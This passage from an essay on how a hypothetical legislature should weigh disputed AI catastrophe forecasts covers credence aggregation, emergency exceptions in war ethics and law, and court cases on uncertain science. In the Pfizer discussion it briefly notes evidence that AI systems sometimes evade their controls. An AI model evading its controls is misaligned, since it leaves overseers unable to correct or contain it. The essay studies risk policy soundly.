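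A more cautious rule about rights would allow infringing one only if the net benefit is positive at every probability in the range. At 0.4 percent, lifting the ban brings an expected benefit of 0.08 and a loss of 1, so this rule keeps the ban. Both this rule and the previous one could be called "worst-case" rules, but the previous one guards against the worst case for humanity, while this one guards against infringing the child's right for too little benefit.

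More permissive rules allow any option that is best at some probability in the range. Lifting the ban is best at 10 percent and keeping it is best at 0.4 percent, so both are allowed and the legislature has to choose on other grounds.

| Rule for a range of 0.4% to 10% | Result when the threshold is 5% |
|---|---|
| Choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad | Lift the ban |
| Infringe the right only if that is better at every probability in the range | Keep the ban |
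| Allow any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |

Under the first rule, the most alarmed adviser decides the question, and under the second, the calmest one does. If the legislature heard a third witness who put the risk at 50 percent or at one in a billion, the range would stretch to include that figure. The legislature would have to decide which opinions belong in the range, which is much the same problem as deciding how much weight to give them in an average.

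Elga has a more general objection to imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he describes someone offering you two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. In the first, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. In the second, you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will be offered both. Taking both guarantees you $5, so refusing both would be foolish.

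Someone with a single credence who judges each bet by its expected value will never refuse both, because the first is worth taking if the claim is less than 60 percent likely and the second if it is more than 40 percent likely. But suppose your credence ranges from 10 to 80 percent. The first bet has an expected loss of $5 if the probability is 80 percent, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 if it is 10 percent. All three rules would let you refuse the first bet and then the second. Elga concludes that there is no good way to act on imprecise credences, and that rational people therefore don't have them.

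Defenders of imprecise credence can reply that you should judge the two bets as a single plan. Taking both bets is better than taking neither at every probability in the range, so any sensible rule for comparing whole plans will forbid refusing both. Elga answers that having refused the first bet makes no difference to what you could win or lose on the second, so it is odd for that past refusal to affect whether you may refuse the second.

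This is a difficulty for a gambler, but less of one for a legislature. People expect laws to fit together, and they can reasonably ask a legislature to take account of what it decided last month. Elga's argument still shows that the legislature shouldn't judge each AI-risk measure in isolation, because it might then reject two measures that together would certainly have done some good.

### Whether to use the estimates at all

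titotal takes a more sceptical view, that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. One of his reasons is that, as mentioned earlier, the public's estimates were far lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

He also argues that more data would not necessarily help. Researchers have compiled a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause our extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure very seriously, because the largest attack in the data is so far from extinction that a slight bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller. No comparable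 list exists for deaths caused by AI, and a list of deaths from today's systems would be of little use for predicting deaths from future ones.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such estimates by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned of the danger. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and when doing nothing is just one of the options, people have to use the estimates they have.

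The legislature is in that position because it must either keep the ban or lift it. It could ignore the estimates and rely on the burden of proof, which would leave the ban in place. This is workable, but in effect it treats the risk as too small to justify the measure, and the legislature can't know that without some idea of the probability. A rough estimate may be enough if the decision would be the same across a wide range of probabilities.

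### When the disagreement makes no difference

The choice between averages and ranges has mattered so far because the threshold of 5 percent lies between 0.4 and 10 percent. This threshold is the required probability, *C*/(*rH*), where *C* is how bad it is to infringe the right, *r* is the chance that the measure averts the catastrophe and *H* is the size of the catastrophe. If *C* stays at 1 and *r* at 2 percent, the threshold depends only on *H*.

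| Size of the catastrophe (*H*) | Required probability | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | Keep the ban | Keep the ban |
| 1,000 | 5% | Keep the ban | Lift the ban |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | Lift the ban | Lift the ban |

When *H* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. Both advisers' estimates then exceed it, as do the arithmetic mean of 5.2 percent, the geometric figure of 2.1 percent and the corrected estimate of 0.88 percent. All three rules for acting on a range also give the same answer. The advisers still disagree as much as before, but the legislature no longer needs to know which of them is right, so it would gain nothing by waiting for research that could only settle that question.

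With these values of *C* and *r*, the disagreement changes the decision only if *H* is between 500 and 12,500. A legislature should therefore work out its threshold before it spends months trying to reconcile its advisers.

This test assumes that the true risk lies between the two estimates, but it might lie outside that range if the advisers had independent evidence. In the earlier example where both began at 0.1 percent, their combined evidence supported a risk of 31 percent. With *H* at 200, that would justify lifting the ban, even though neither adviser's own estimate would.

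The threshold depends on *r* as much as on *H*, so choosing a very large *H*, for instance by counting everyone who might ever live, won't necessarily let sponsors escape the disagreement. If *H* is 100,000 and *r*, the chance that embryo editing averts the catastrophe, is 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, the threshold is back at 5 percent and the advisers' disagreement matters again. The advisers are arguing about forecasts of the danger from AI, and those forecasts don't include an estimate of *r*.

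## What emergency exceptions in ethics and law require

Philosophers of war, human rights courts, international lawyers and American judges have already described emergency exceptions that can justify acting against rights. They differ over how likely, how imminent and how well evidenced the danger must be.

### Killing civilians in a supreme emergency

In late 1940 Britain began to bomb the centres of German cities, a policy that killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) holds that these civilians had a right not to be attacked and still had it when they were bombed. But he argues that a government may override this right in a supreme emergency, when a danger is both unusually horrifying and imminent. A horrifying danger that is still far off does not qualify, and neither does an imminent defeat in which a country would lose only some territory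 or money.

On Walzer's account, Britain faced a supreme emergency for about two years after the fall of France in the summer of 1940. A Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and it seemed close. Bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, but at night their crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer doesn't say how probable a Nazi victory had to be to justify the bombing. He has no idea how anyone would calculate the probability, and he isn't sure that a different figure would affect the moral argument unless it was very different. But he says that the more certain a German victory appeared without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was.

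Walzer also admits that the leaders could not know whether the bombing would help. They had to "wager" a crime that was certain against an evil that might not come, and even a leader who won the war might have killed those people unnecessarily. Walzer demands that a leader decide carefully, studying the case as closely as possible, taking the best advice and looking for alternatives. The leader's fear must not be hysterical or self-serving.

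This sets a standard for the inquiry but almost none for how probable the catastrophe must be. In the earlier formula, the required probability was *C*/(*rH*). If the catastrophe *H* is immeasurably bad, the required probability is close to zero, even if the chance *r* that the measure works is small. The main limit on the exception is then the requirement that the catastrophe be imminent.

Walzer applies that demand strictly. Early in the Second World War, Churchill, then in charge of the navy, spoke of a "supreme emergency" in arguing that Britain should mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Walzer rejects the argument because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Their estimate of how much losing the ore would harm Germany was honest but greatly exaggerated.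 Britain laid the mines in April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and American help had opened other ways to win, yet most of the civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb were refugees who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress, but the programme continued and the United States used the bomb on Japan. Edits to embryos would likewise remain if the forecast that prompted them turned out to be wrong.

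Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, agrees with Walzer that a disaster can justify killing civilians, but thinks Walzer focuses on the enormity of the threat and neglects the enormity of killing innocent people to avert it. He argues that a government must have very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will prevent the disaster and that nothing else will. He accepts only two disasters as grave enough, the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its land, because a vaguer test would let any frightened nation declare an emergency. He doesn't think Britain's bombing of German cities qualified.

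Much of the dispute about AI concerns *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, but Primoratz's strictest requirement concerns *r*. The sponsors of embryo editing would fail his test even if everyone accepted the worried adviser's estimate of 10 percent, because they can only guess what edited children would achieve and have not shown that other ways of making AI safer would fail.

Daniel Statman's *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012) raises a different difficulty. If a people may kill thousands of civilians to save itself from a massacre, it should be allowed to kill several hundred to save itself from a less deadly attack, and so on down to ordinary wars. By the same reasoning, if a nearly certain massacre justifies killing thousands, a one in ten chance of one might seem to justify killing hundreds. Statman thinks the most attractive solution is to treat the rules of war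 as a kind of agreement, but he isn't sure that it works. In *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National Defence* (2006), he also rejects the idea that a threatened group simply faces a tragic dilemma.

Statman's definition of a supreme emergency requires much stronger evidence than Walzer's. It covers only cases where extraordinary means can prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise be inevitable. Neither of the legislature's advisers thinks an AI catastrophe is inevitable, so even the worried one is not describing a supreme emergency by Statman's definition.

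These wartime cases all involve an enemy, but an AI catastrophe might not. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, imagines farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly flu virus is emerging among them. The farmers don't know this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent a pandemic is to do something normally forbidden, such as isolating them or forcing them to take drugs whose side effects are sometimes lethal. Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine could cover this case, since a disease, like an enemy, can destroy a community.

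But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Walzer forbids any measure that would bring about a worse disaster, and in an emergency people are likely to be worse than usual at foreseeing the results of their actions. The embryo-editing proposal is also harder to defend than forcing drugs on the farmers, because the farmers are at least the source of the virus, whereas the future child has nothing to do with the danger from AI.

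### Suspending human rights

Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogating from them. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits this in a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government must also tell the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, according to a factsheet from the European Court of Human Rights. Several governments derogated in 2020 because of Covid-19. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, sets nearly the same test and also requires the government to officially proclaim the emergency.

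Governments may not suspend some rights even in an emergency. Both treaties include the ban on torture among these, and the Covenant's article on torture also forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. If the first heritable edits counted as experiments on the future child, the Covenant would forbid them whatever the evidence about AI, though it is unclear whether the article protects someone who was an embryo at the time. The Oviedo Convention lets governments restrict some of its protections for public safety, but not those in its article on the human genome.

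In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. In the French version of the judgment, which is the authentic one, the danger must also be imminent. Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. The Court found that Ireland had reasonably inferred such a crisis from several facts together, including the existence of a secret army and an alarming increase in its attacks, so the government's forecast rested on violence that had already happened.

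In the *Greek Case* (1969), the government lacked such facts. Army officers had seized power in Greece in April 1967 and suspended rights, claiming that they had prevented a Communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints under the Convention, held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, must threaten the organised life of the whole nation, and must be one that ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate to deal with. The Commission placed the burden of proof on the Greek government and found that the government had not met it. There was even evidence that nobody had planned a takeover for that time, and that neither the army nor the police had seriously expected one.

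Terrorism made imminence harder to judge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government derogated from the right to liberty so that it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorist suspects it could not deport. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain, and no other Council of Europe member derogated. The detainees argued that there was no imminent emergency.

In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the requirement of imminence does not force a state to wait for disaster to strike before it acts. It also held that courts should judge the emergency mainly on the facts known when the government derogated, but may consider what came to light later, such as the London bombings of July 2005. According to a summary of the case on the legal website Law and Pluralism, an emergency can exist even when the functioning of the state's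 institutions is not gravely endangered.

Britain still lost the main part of the case. The House of Lords had ruled in 2004 that the detentions went further than the situation strictly required, because they applied only to foreigners although some British citizens posed the same threat. The European Court agreed. Both courts were lenient about whether there was an emergency but much stricter about whether the detentions were a proper response to it.

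Lord Hoffmann was the only one of the nine Law Lords in the 2004 case to deny that there was an emergency. Despite what he called the fiasco over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, he accepted that the evidence of terrorist plots was credible. But he thought Britain would survive even a successful attack with its institutions and values intact, so the plots did not threaten the life of the nation. More evidence of plots would not have changed his mind, because he disagreed with his colleagues about what kind of harm counts. The sponsors of embryo editing invoke a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity. That would easily be grave enough for Lord Hoffmann, but it is much less certain to happen.

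The other judges gave great weight to the government's opinion. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, said that deciding whether there was an emergency meant predicting what people around the world might do. He said that "reasonable and informed minds may differ" about such predictions, and that a prediction isn't unreasonable just because the event never happens. The European Court also gives national authorities wide discretion, known as a margin of appreciation, because they are closer to events than an international judge is.

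When a court defers to a legislature, it lets the legislature judge the evidence but doesn't change how much evidence is needed. The court is relying on the legislature to weigh the evidence properly, so the legislature can't treat the court's restraint as permission to be less careful. The case for deference is also weaker for AI than for terrorism, because a government may have secret intelligence about terrorist plots, but a legislature has no special knowledge of what AI systems will do in 2070.

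The Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in 1984 as a guide to the Covenant, are stricter. They don't allow a government to impose emergency measures merely because of an "apprehension of potential danger". The 2009 judgment doesn't contradict this, because the British government had evidence about a known organisation that had just carried out a huge attack elsewhere.

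### Necessity between states

A state that breaks its obligations to another sometimes pleads necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). The state's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Oil was already in the sea, so Britain did not need a forecast to establish the danger. Britain bombed the ship to burn its oil after other remedies had failed.

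*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a case before the International Court of Justice, did depend on forecasts. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, and later argued that the dams would have endangered Budapest's drinking water and damaged the environment. Both sides submitted extensive scientific evidence. The Court found that Hungary had not established a grave and imminent peril, and declined to decide whose science was better because it could reach that finding without doing so.

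The Court accepted that a peril is a risk of damage, not damage that has already occurred, but held that merely fearing a possible peril is not enough. It said that imminence means immediacy or proximity and goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". It added that a peril far in the future can still count as imminent if the state establishes at the time that the delay makes it no less certain and inevitable. The dangers at Nagymaros were mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain. Hungary also had alternatives, such as adding gravel to the river bed and treating the water.

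If astronomers calculated that an asteroid would certainly hit the Earth in 40 years, the peril would be imminent in this sense, but a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would not be. The Court did not suggest that a graver peril could qualify with less certainty, so the sponsors could not make up for a low probability by pointing to the number of lives at stake.

The Commission's commentary on Article 25 is more favourable to states that face disputed science. It notes that informed experts may disagree about whether there is a peril, how grave or imminent it is, and whether the proposed response is the only one available, on matters such as conservation or the safety of large structures. A state can still plead necessity despite some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

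Experts' disagreement about a claim may seem to make it impossible to clearly establish. One answer is that the state must prove only the risk of harm, not that the harm will happen, as in the English care cases. This does little for the sponsors, because their advisers disagree about the size of the risk, and because the Court required certainty that the harm would come when the peril was distant.

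Hungary accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded, much as Thomson's rescuers must offer to pay for the box they break.

### Discounting the danger in American speech cases

For a time, American judges used a test very close to the expected-value formula to decide when the government could punish speech. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. When they appealed, Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech to avoid the danger. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion that three other justices joined.

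Discounting the gravity *H* by its improbability means multiplying it by the probability *p*. The restriction is then justified if *pH* is greater than *C*, the harm to free speech. This is the earlier formula for a measure that is certain to work. Vinson argued that the government did not have to wait until a putsch was about to begin. The European Court reasoned similarly about terrorism 58 years later, but it still required the emergency to be imminent, whereas Hand's formula takes no direct account of time.

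The formula sets no minimum probability. If the violent overthrow of the government would be 100,000 times as bad as imprisoning some people for what they teach, any chance of overthrow above one in 100,000 is enough to justify imprisoning them. Vinson came close to accepting this result when he wrote that an attempted overthrow would be a sufficient evil for Congress to prevent even if it was doomed from the start.

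The justices also disagreed about whether anyone had shown a danger, a question the trial judge had decided himself instead of leaving it to the jury. In his dissent, Justice Douglas objected that the record contained no evidence that the defendants' teaching had created a clear and present danger, and he thought American Communists had little political influence. He wanted "plain and objective proof" that the evil was imminent. Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but also criticized the clear-and-present-danger test. To apply it, judges would have to predict world events that baffled experienced diplomats, and he thought their answers would reflect only their political preferences.

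The Court adopted a different test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally and said on film that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

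*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the Court applies the word "imminent". While police were clearing an antiwar demonstration from a street, Gregory Hess said loudly that the crowd would take the street later, or again. The Court held that he was at most advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time and reversed his conviction.

The justices never formally overruled *Dennis*. Chief Justice Burger even used Hand's formula in a 1976 case about news reports before a murder trial, though he found that the judge had not justified restricting the press. But the gravity of a harm no longer justifies restricting advocacy of violence if the harm is unlikely or far off. A speaker may call for a revolution in ten years' time, however terrible the revolution would be. The state must therefore sometimes tolerate speech with a large expected harm, which is easier to accept when other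 people have ten years to argue against it.

### Whether imminence matters in itself

| Exception | How probable | How near | How well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme emergency, in Walzer's version | No figure, but a stronger case the more certain the disaster | Imminent | Careful study and the best available advice |
| Supreme emergency, in Primoratz's version | No figure | Imminent | Very strong reasons to think the measure will work and nothing else will |
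| Derogation from human rights | No figure | Actual or imminent, without waiting for disaster | Facts known at the time, with deference to the government |
| State necessity | More than possible, and certain if distant | Imminent, or distant but inevitable | Clearly established on the evidence reasonably available |
| *Dennis* | Any probability, if the evil is grave enough | No fixed limit | The judges' own assessment |
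| *Brandenburg* | Likely | Imminent | Proof about the particular speech |

Nearly all these exceptions require the threat to be imminent, but it is hard to see why timing should matter in itself. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her in a week, and she can overpower him only today. The killing is not imminent, yet few of us would tell her to wait. Accordingly, the test under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, is whether the defender believes that force is immediately necessary, rather than whether the attack is imminent.

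Walzer takes a similar view of first strikes in war. He thinks Israel was justified in attacking Egypt in June 1967, although Egypt probably did not intend to start the war itself. He requires a "sufficient threat" rather than an imminent attack, meaning that the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and that waiting greatly magnifies the risk. Waiting was risky for Israel because it relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, while Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely. Walzer may be more permissive here than he is about bombing cities because a first strike against an army does not deliberately target civilians.

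In these cases, a danger's nearness matters mainly because it suggests that people can't safely wait. Justice Brandeis gave the same reason for requiring imminence in speech cases. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), he wrote that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency can justify silencing the speaker. Nearness can also be a proxy for certainty, since people can usually predict next week better than the next half-century. The International Court of Justice seems to have had this in mind when it said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was inevitable.

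Still, imminence is worth keeping as a separate test. Governments exaggerate how certain they are and overlook alternatives, and outsiders can more easily check whether an army is moving than whether an official's estimate is honest. Churchill in the first months of the war and the Greek officers in 1967 claimed they had to act, and the lack of immediate danger was good evidence that they didn't have to. A strict imminence requirement will sometimes forbid a justified measure, like the prisoner's escape, but it will also stop many unjustified ones.

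The sponsors of embryo editing have trouble with the imminence requirement whichever forecast they rely on. If the catastrophe is close, the edited children will be too young to prevent it. If it is decades away, the sponsors have to show either that it is almost certain or that the legislature can't safely wait. They could reasonably argue that the legislature must act long before the danger arrives, because children who are to help in 2050 must be born by about 2030. But this argument doesn't show that the legislature can't wait another year, since children born a year later could help in 2051.

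The expected harm from waiting can be estimated roughly. The medians Bloomberg reported for LEAP's experts left about 3 percentage points of risk between 2050 and 2100. If that risk is spread evenly, each year of delay means the edited children would come too late to help avert about 0.06 percentage points of it. Suppose again that the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as infringing the right and that the measure has a 2 percent chance of averting it. The expected harm from a year's delay is then 0.0006 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.012, or just over a hundredth of the harm of infringing the right. The legislature could use that year to look for measures that infringe nobody's rights.

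If the catastrophe were 100,000 times as bad, the expected harm from the same delay would be 1.2, more than the harm of the infringement. Under Hand's formula, the legislature would have a reason to act at once. Under the tests in *Brandenburg* and *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the greater severity would make no difference, because the danger would be no nearer or more certain.

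## How courts and regulators act when experts disagree

The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea about the Danube dams without deciding whose science was better. Judges and regulators can't always avoid scientific disputes. They have had to act on disputed claims about violent video games, hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, and whether a physics experiment might destroy the Earth.

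### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics organisation, operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator on the Swiss-French border. Before it reached full power, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow by swallowing the matter around them. Most physicists saw no danger. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm, and that certain very dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

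Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii in 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider. The judge dismissed the case that September because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. Wagner appealed and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The appeals judges held that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm", only a speculative fear. They added that the US government did not control the collider.

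Tan describes a stranger argument the government made against Sancho. The government said he had alleged no injury specific to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the entire world. On that reasoning, nobody could sue over a danger that threatened everybody.

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the German courts to make Germany, a CERN member, press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had refuted the warnings by experiment. She relied on her constitutional right to life and physical integrity, and believed that, at worst, the Earth might have less than five years left. The lower courts refused, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to hear her complaint.

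Parts of the court's decision sound favourable to her. The judges said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic results, current science must be able to rule them out for practical purposes. If experts seriously discuss how such a disaster could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any contribution of its own to the risk.

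But the judges required her to show first that there was any danger. She could not do this by citing isolated warnings or challenging the government to refute them. She also could not rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics, and had to answer the arguments against her at an adequate scientific level. Any further assumptions had to be compatible with well-established knowledge, and she could not invent a chain of causes for the case if nobody could check it independently. She had mentioned "atto-quasars" and "superfluidity", but by her own account nobody had published these ideas or even outlined them.

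Germany's Federal Constitutional Court added that the size of the feared disaster did not exempt the complainant from these requirements. Otherwise the authorities could not tell relevant warnings from prophecies, and anyone could stop a research project by inventing a suitable warning. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, while most scientists thought the models had been disproved.

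Like the earlier formula, the German court accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but it first requires the complainant to give a coherent and checkable account of how the harm could happen.

Warnings about AI would probably pass that test. Many qualified researchers publish them and answer their critics, and outsiders can check some of the claims by testing AI systems. The sponsors of embryo editing would have more trouble passing it, because they would also need to explain coherently how edited children would reduce the danger.

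### Judging the experts instead of the physics

In an American case like Wagner's, a judge may have to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity while the case is pending. She normally compares the harm from wrongly refusing the order with the harm from wrongly granting it. Eric Johnson argues in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that this analysis begins to fail when the alleged harm is the destruction of the planet.

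Suppose, as a rough figure, that the life of each of the 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 is valued at $10 million. Giving up the $8 billion collider would then be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above about one in 8.5 million. No judge could tell from conflicting testimony about black holes whether the chance was higher or lower than that.

Johnson argues that a judge can examine the experts and their institution without settling the physics. She can ask how secure the underlying theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether the experts neglected inconvenient possibilities, and what they stood to lose if the answer was unwelcome.

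A judge who asked these questions about the collider would have found some grounds for concern. Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues wrote CERN's 2008 safety report. All five worked in CERN's own theory division, though one had his permanent post in Moscow. The safety argument had also changed. CERN's 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, and the 2008 report added the evidence from dense stars in case they did not.

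Neither fact shows that the report was wrong. Physicists may add an argument because they are careful, and the people best able to assess a collider will usually be people who want one. A group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, opposed Wagner's appeal in a brief, calling his claim speculative and lacking in credibility (Atlantic Legal Foundation, 2009). In terms of the earlier formula for flawed arguments, Johnson's questions help a judge estimate how likely the safety argument is to be sound, but not how dangerous the collider would be if the argument were unsound.

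A legislature could put the same questions to its advisers on AI. Some safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried, and people at AI companies may gain a great deal if nobody restricts them. A statement against the speaker's interests is normally more credible, but an executive who seems to make one by saying that his own product could destroy humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is.

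### Who loses when the evidence is ambiguous

California prohibited the sale of violent video games to minors. Psychologists disagreed about whether such games make children aggressive, and the state argued that its legislature could choose between competing studies. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), applying the rule that a state that restricts speech because of its content must show that the restriction is necessary to solve an actual problem. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that because California "bears the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof will not suffice".

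The studies were weak evidence of real harm. One found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's own expert admitted that the effects were about as large as those of watching cartoons, which the state had not restricted. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that many of the studies supported the law and that judges should leave such technical disputes to elected legislators.

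The Court had taken an approach closer to Breyer's in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007). Congress had banned one method of later abortion without an exception for the woman's health, and doctors disagreed about whether the method was sometimes safer than the alternatives. The Court had struck down a similar Nebraska law in 2000, treating such disagreement as a sign of risk that women should not have to bear. In *Gonzales*, five of the nine justices upheld the ban, holding that legislatures have wide discretion where there is medical and scientific uncertainty.

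In his majority opinion, Justice Kennedy noted that some of Congress's findings were wrong, including the claim that no medical school taught the method. He also wrote that courts must review the facts themselves when constitutional rights are at stake. The Court upheld the ban because doctors genuinely disagreed and because other methods, which he regarded as safe, remained legal.

The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but it still follows this approach to uncertainty. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), it cited *Gonzales* when it upheld Tennessee's ban on treating transgender minors with puberty blockers and hormones.

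If a court protected the future child's right as strongly as *Brown* protects speech, the sponsors of embryo editing would bear the risk of uncertainty, so disagreement between an adviser who estimates 0.4 percent and one who estimates 10 percent would count against them. A court that followed *Gonzales* would probably accept the legislature's decision either way.

### Acting on a minority opinion

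Environmental and health regulators often act before the science is settled, and they usually justify this with the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify such measures.

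In *EC-Hormones* (1998), a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute, the United States and Canada challenged the European Communities' ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules require such health measures to be based on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the assessment need not reflect the majority view among scientists. It added that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources, especially when the risk is life-threatening.

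The Europeans still lost. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat produced with certain hormones. The Appellate Body found this single opinion insufficient because Lucier had not based it on his own studies of hormone residues in meat. A government relying on a minority view therefore needs research on the particular risk as well as a qualified expert. A machine-learning researcher who answers "10 percent" in a survey without having studied the arguments about catastrophe is in much the same position as Lucier, although thousands of such researchers have answered.

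In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002), a European Union court reviewed a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The EU feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Its scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern. The EU imposed the ban anyway, and Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued.

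The court upheld the ban. It held that the authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a scientifically unverified conjecture. But they need not wait for proof that the harm is real if the available data provide adequate evidence of the risk. They may also reject their scientific committee's conclusions if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

In *Pfizer*, regulators could point to a known mechanism, because resistance was already spreading among bacteria and the dispute was about how much the feed additive contributed to it. For AI, there is similar evidence that systems sometimes evade their controls, but the step from there to a catastrophe depends much more on theory. The two cases also concerned trade and a company's profits. A measure that infringes a child's right would need stronger support than one that stops a company from selling a product.

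### Whether precaution rules out every choice

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its unknown side effects but leaves others without a treatment that might have saved them. Approving the drug and delaying it both risk serious harm, so the principle rules out both. It seems to give guidance only when people overlook the risks on one side. Sunstein still defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

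In the debate over embryo editing, for example, the sponsors can argue that a possible AI catastrophe justifies lifting the ban before all the evidence is in. Defenders of the ban can use the same reasoning to keep it, because editing may have unknown effects that the edited children would pass on to their descendants.

Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that Sunstein's objection applies only to a vague version of the principle. A usable version has to state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. Steel also requires that the version used to recommend a precaution not recommend against it as well. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, he prefers the one that achieves the aim at the least cost.

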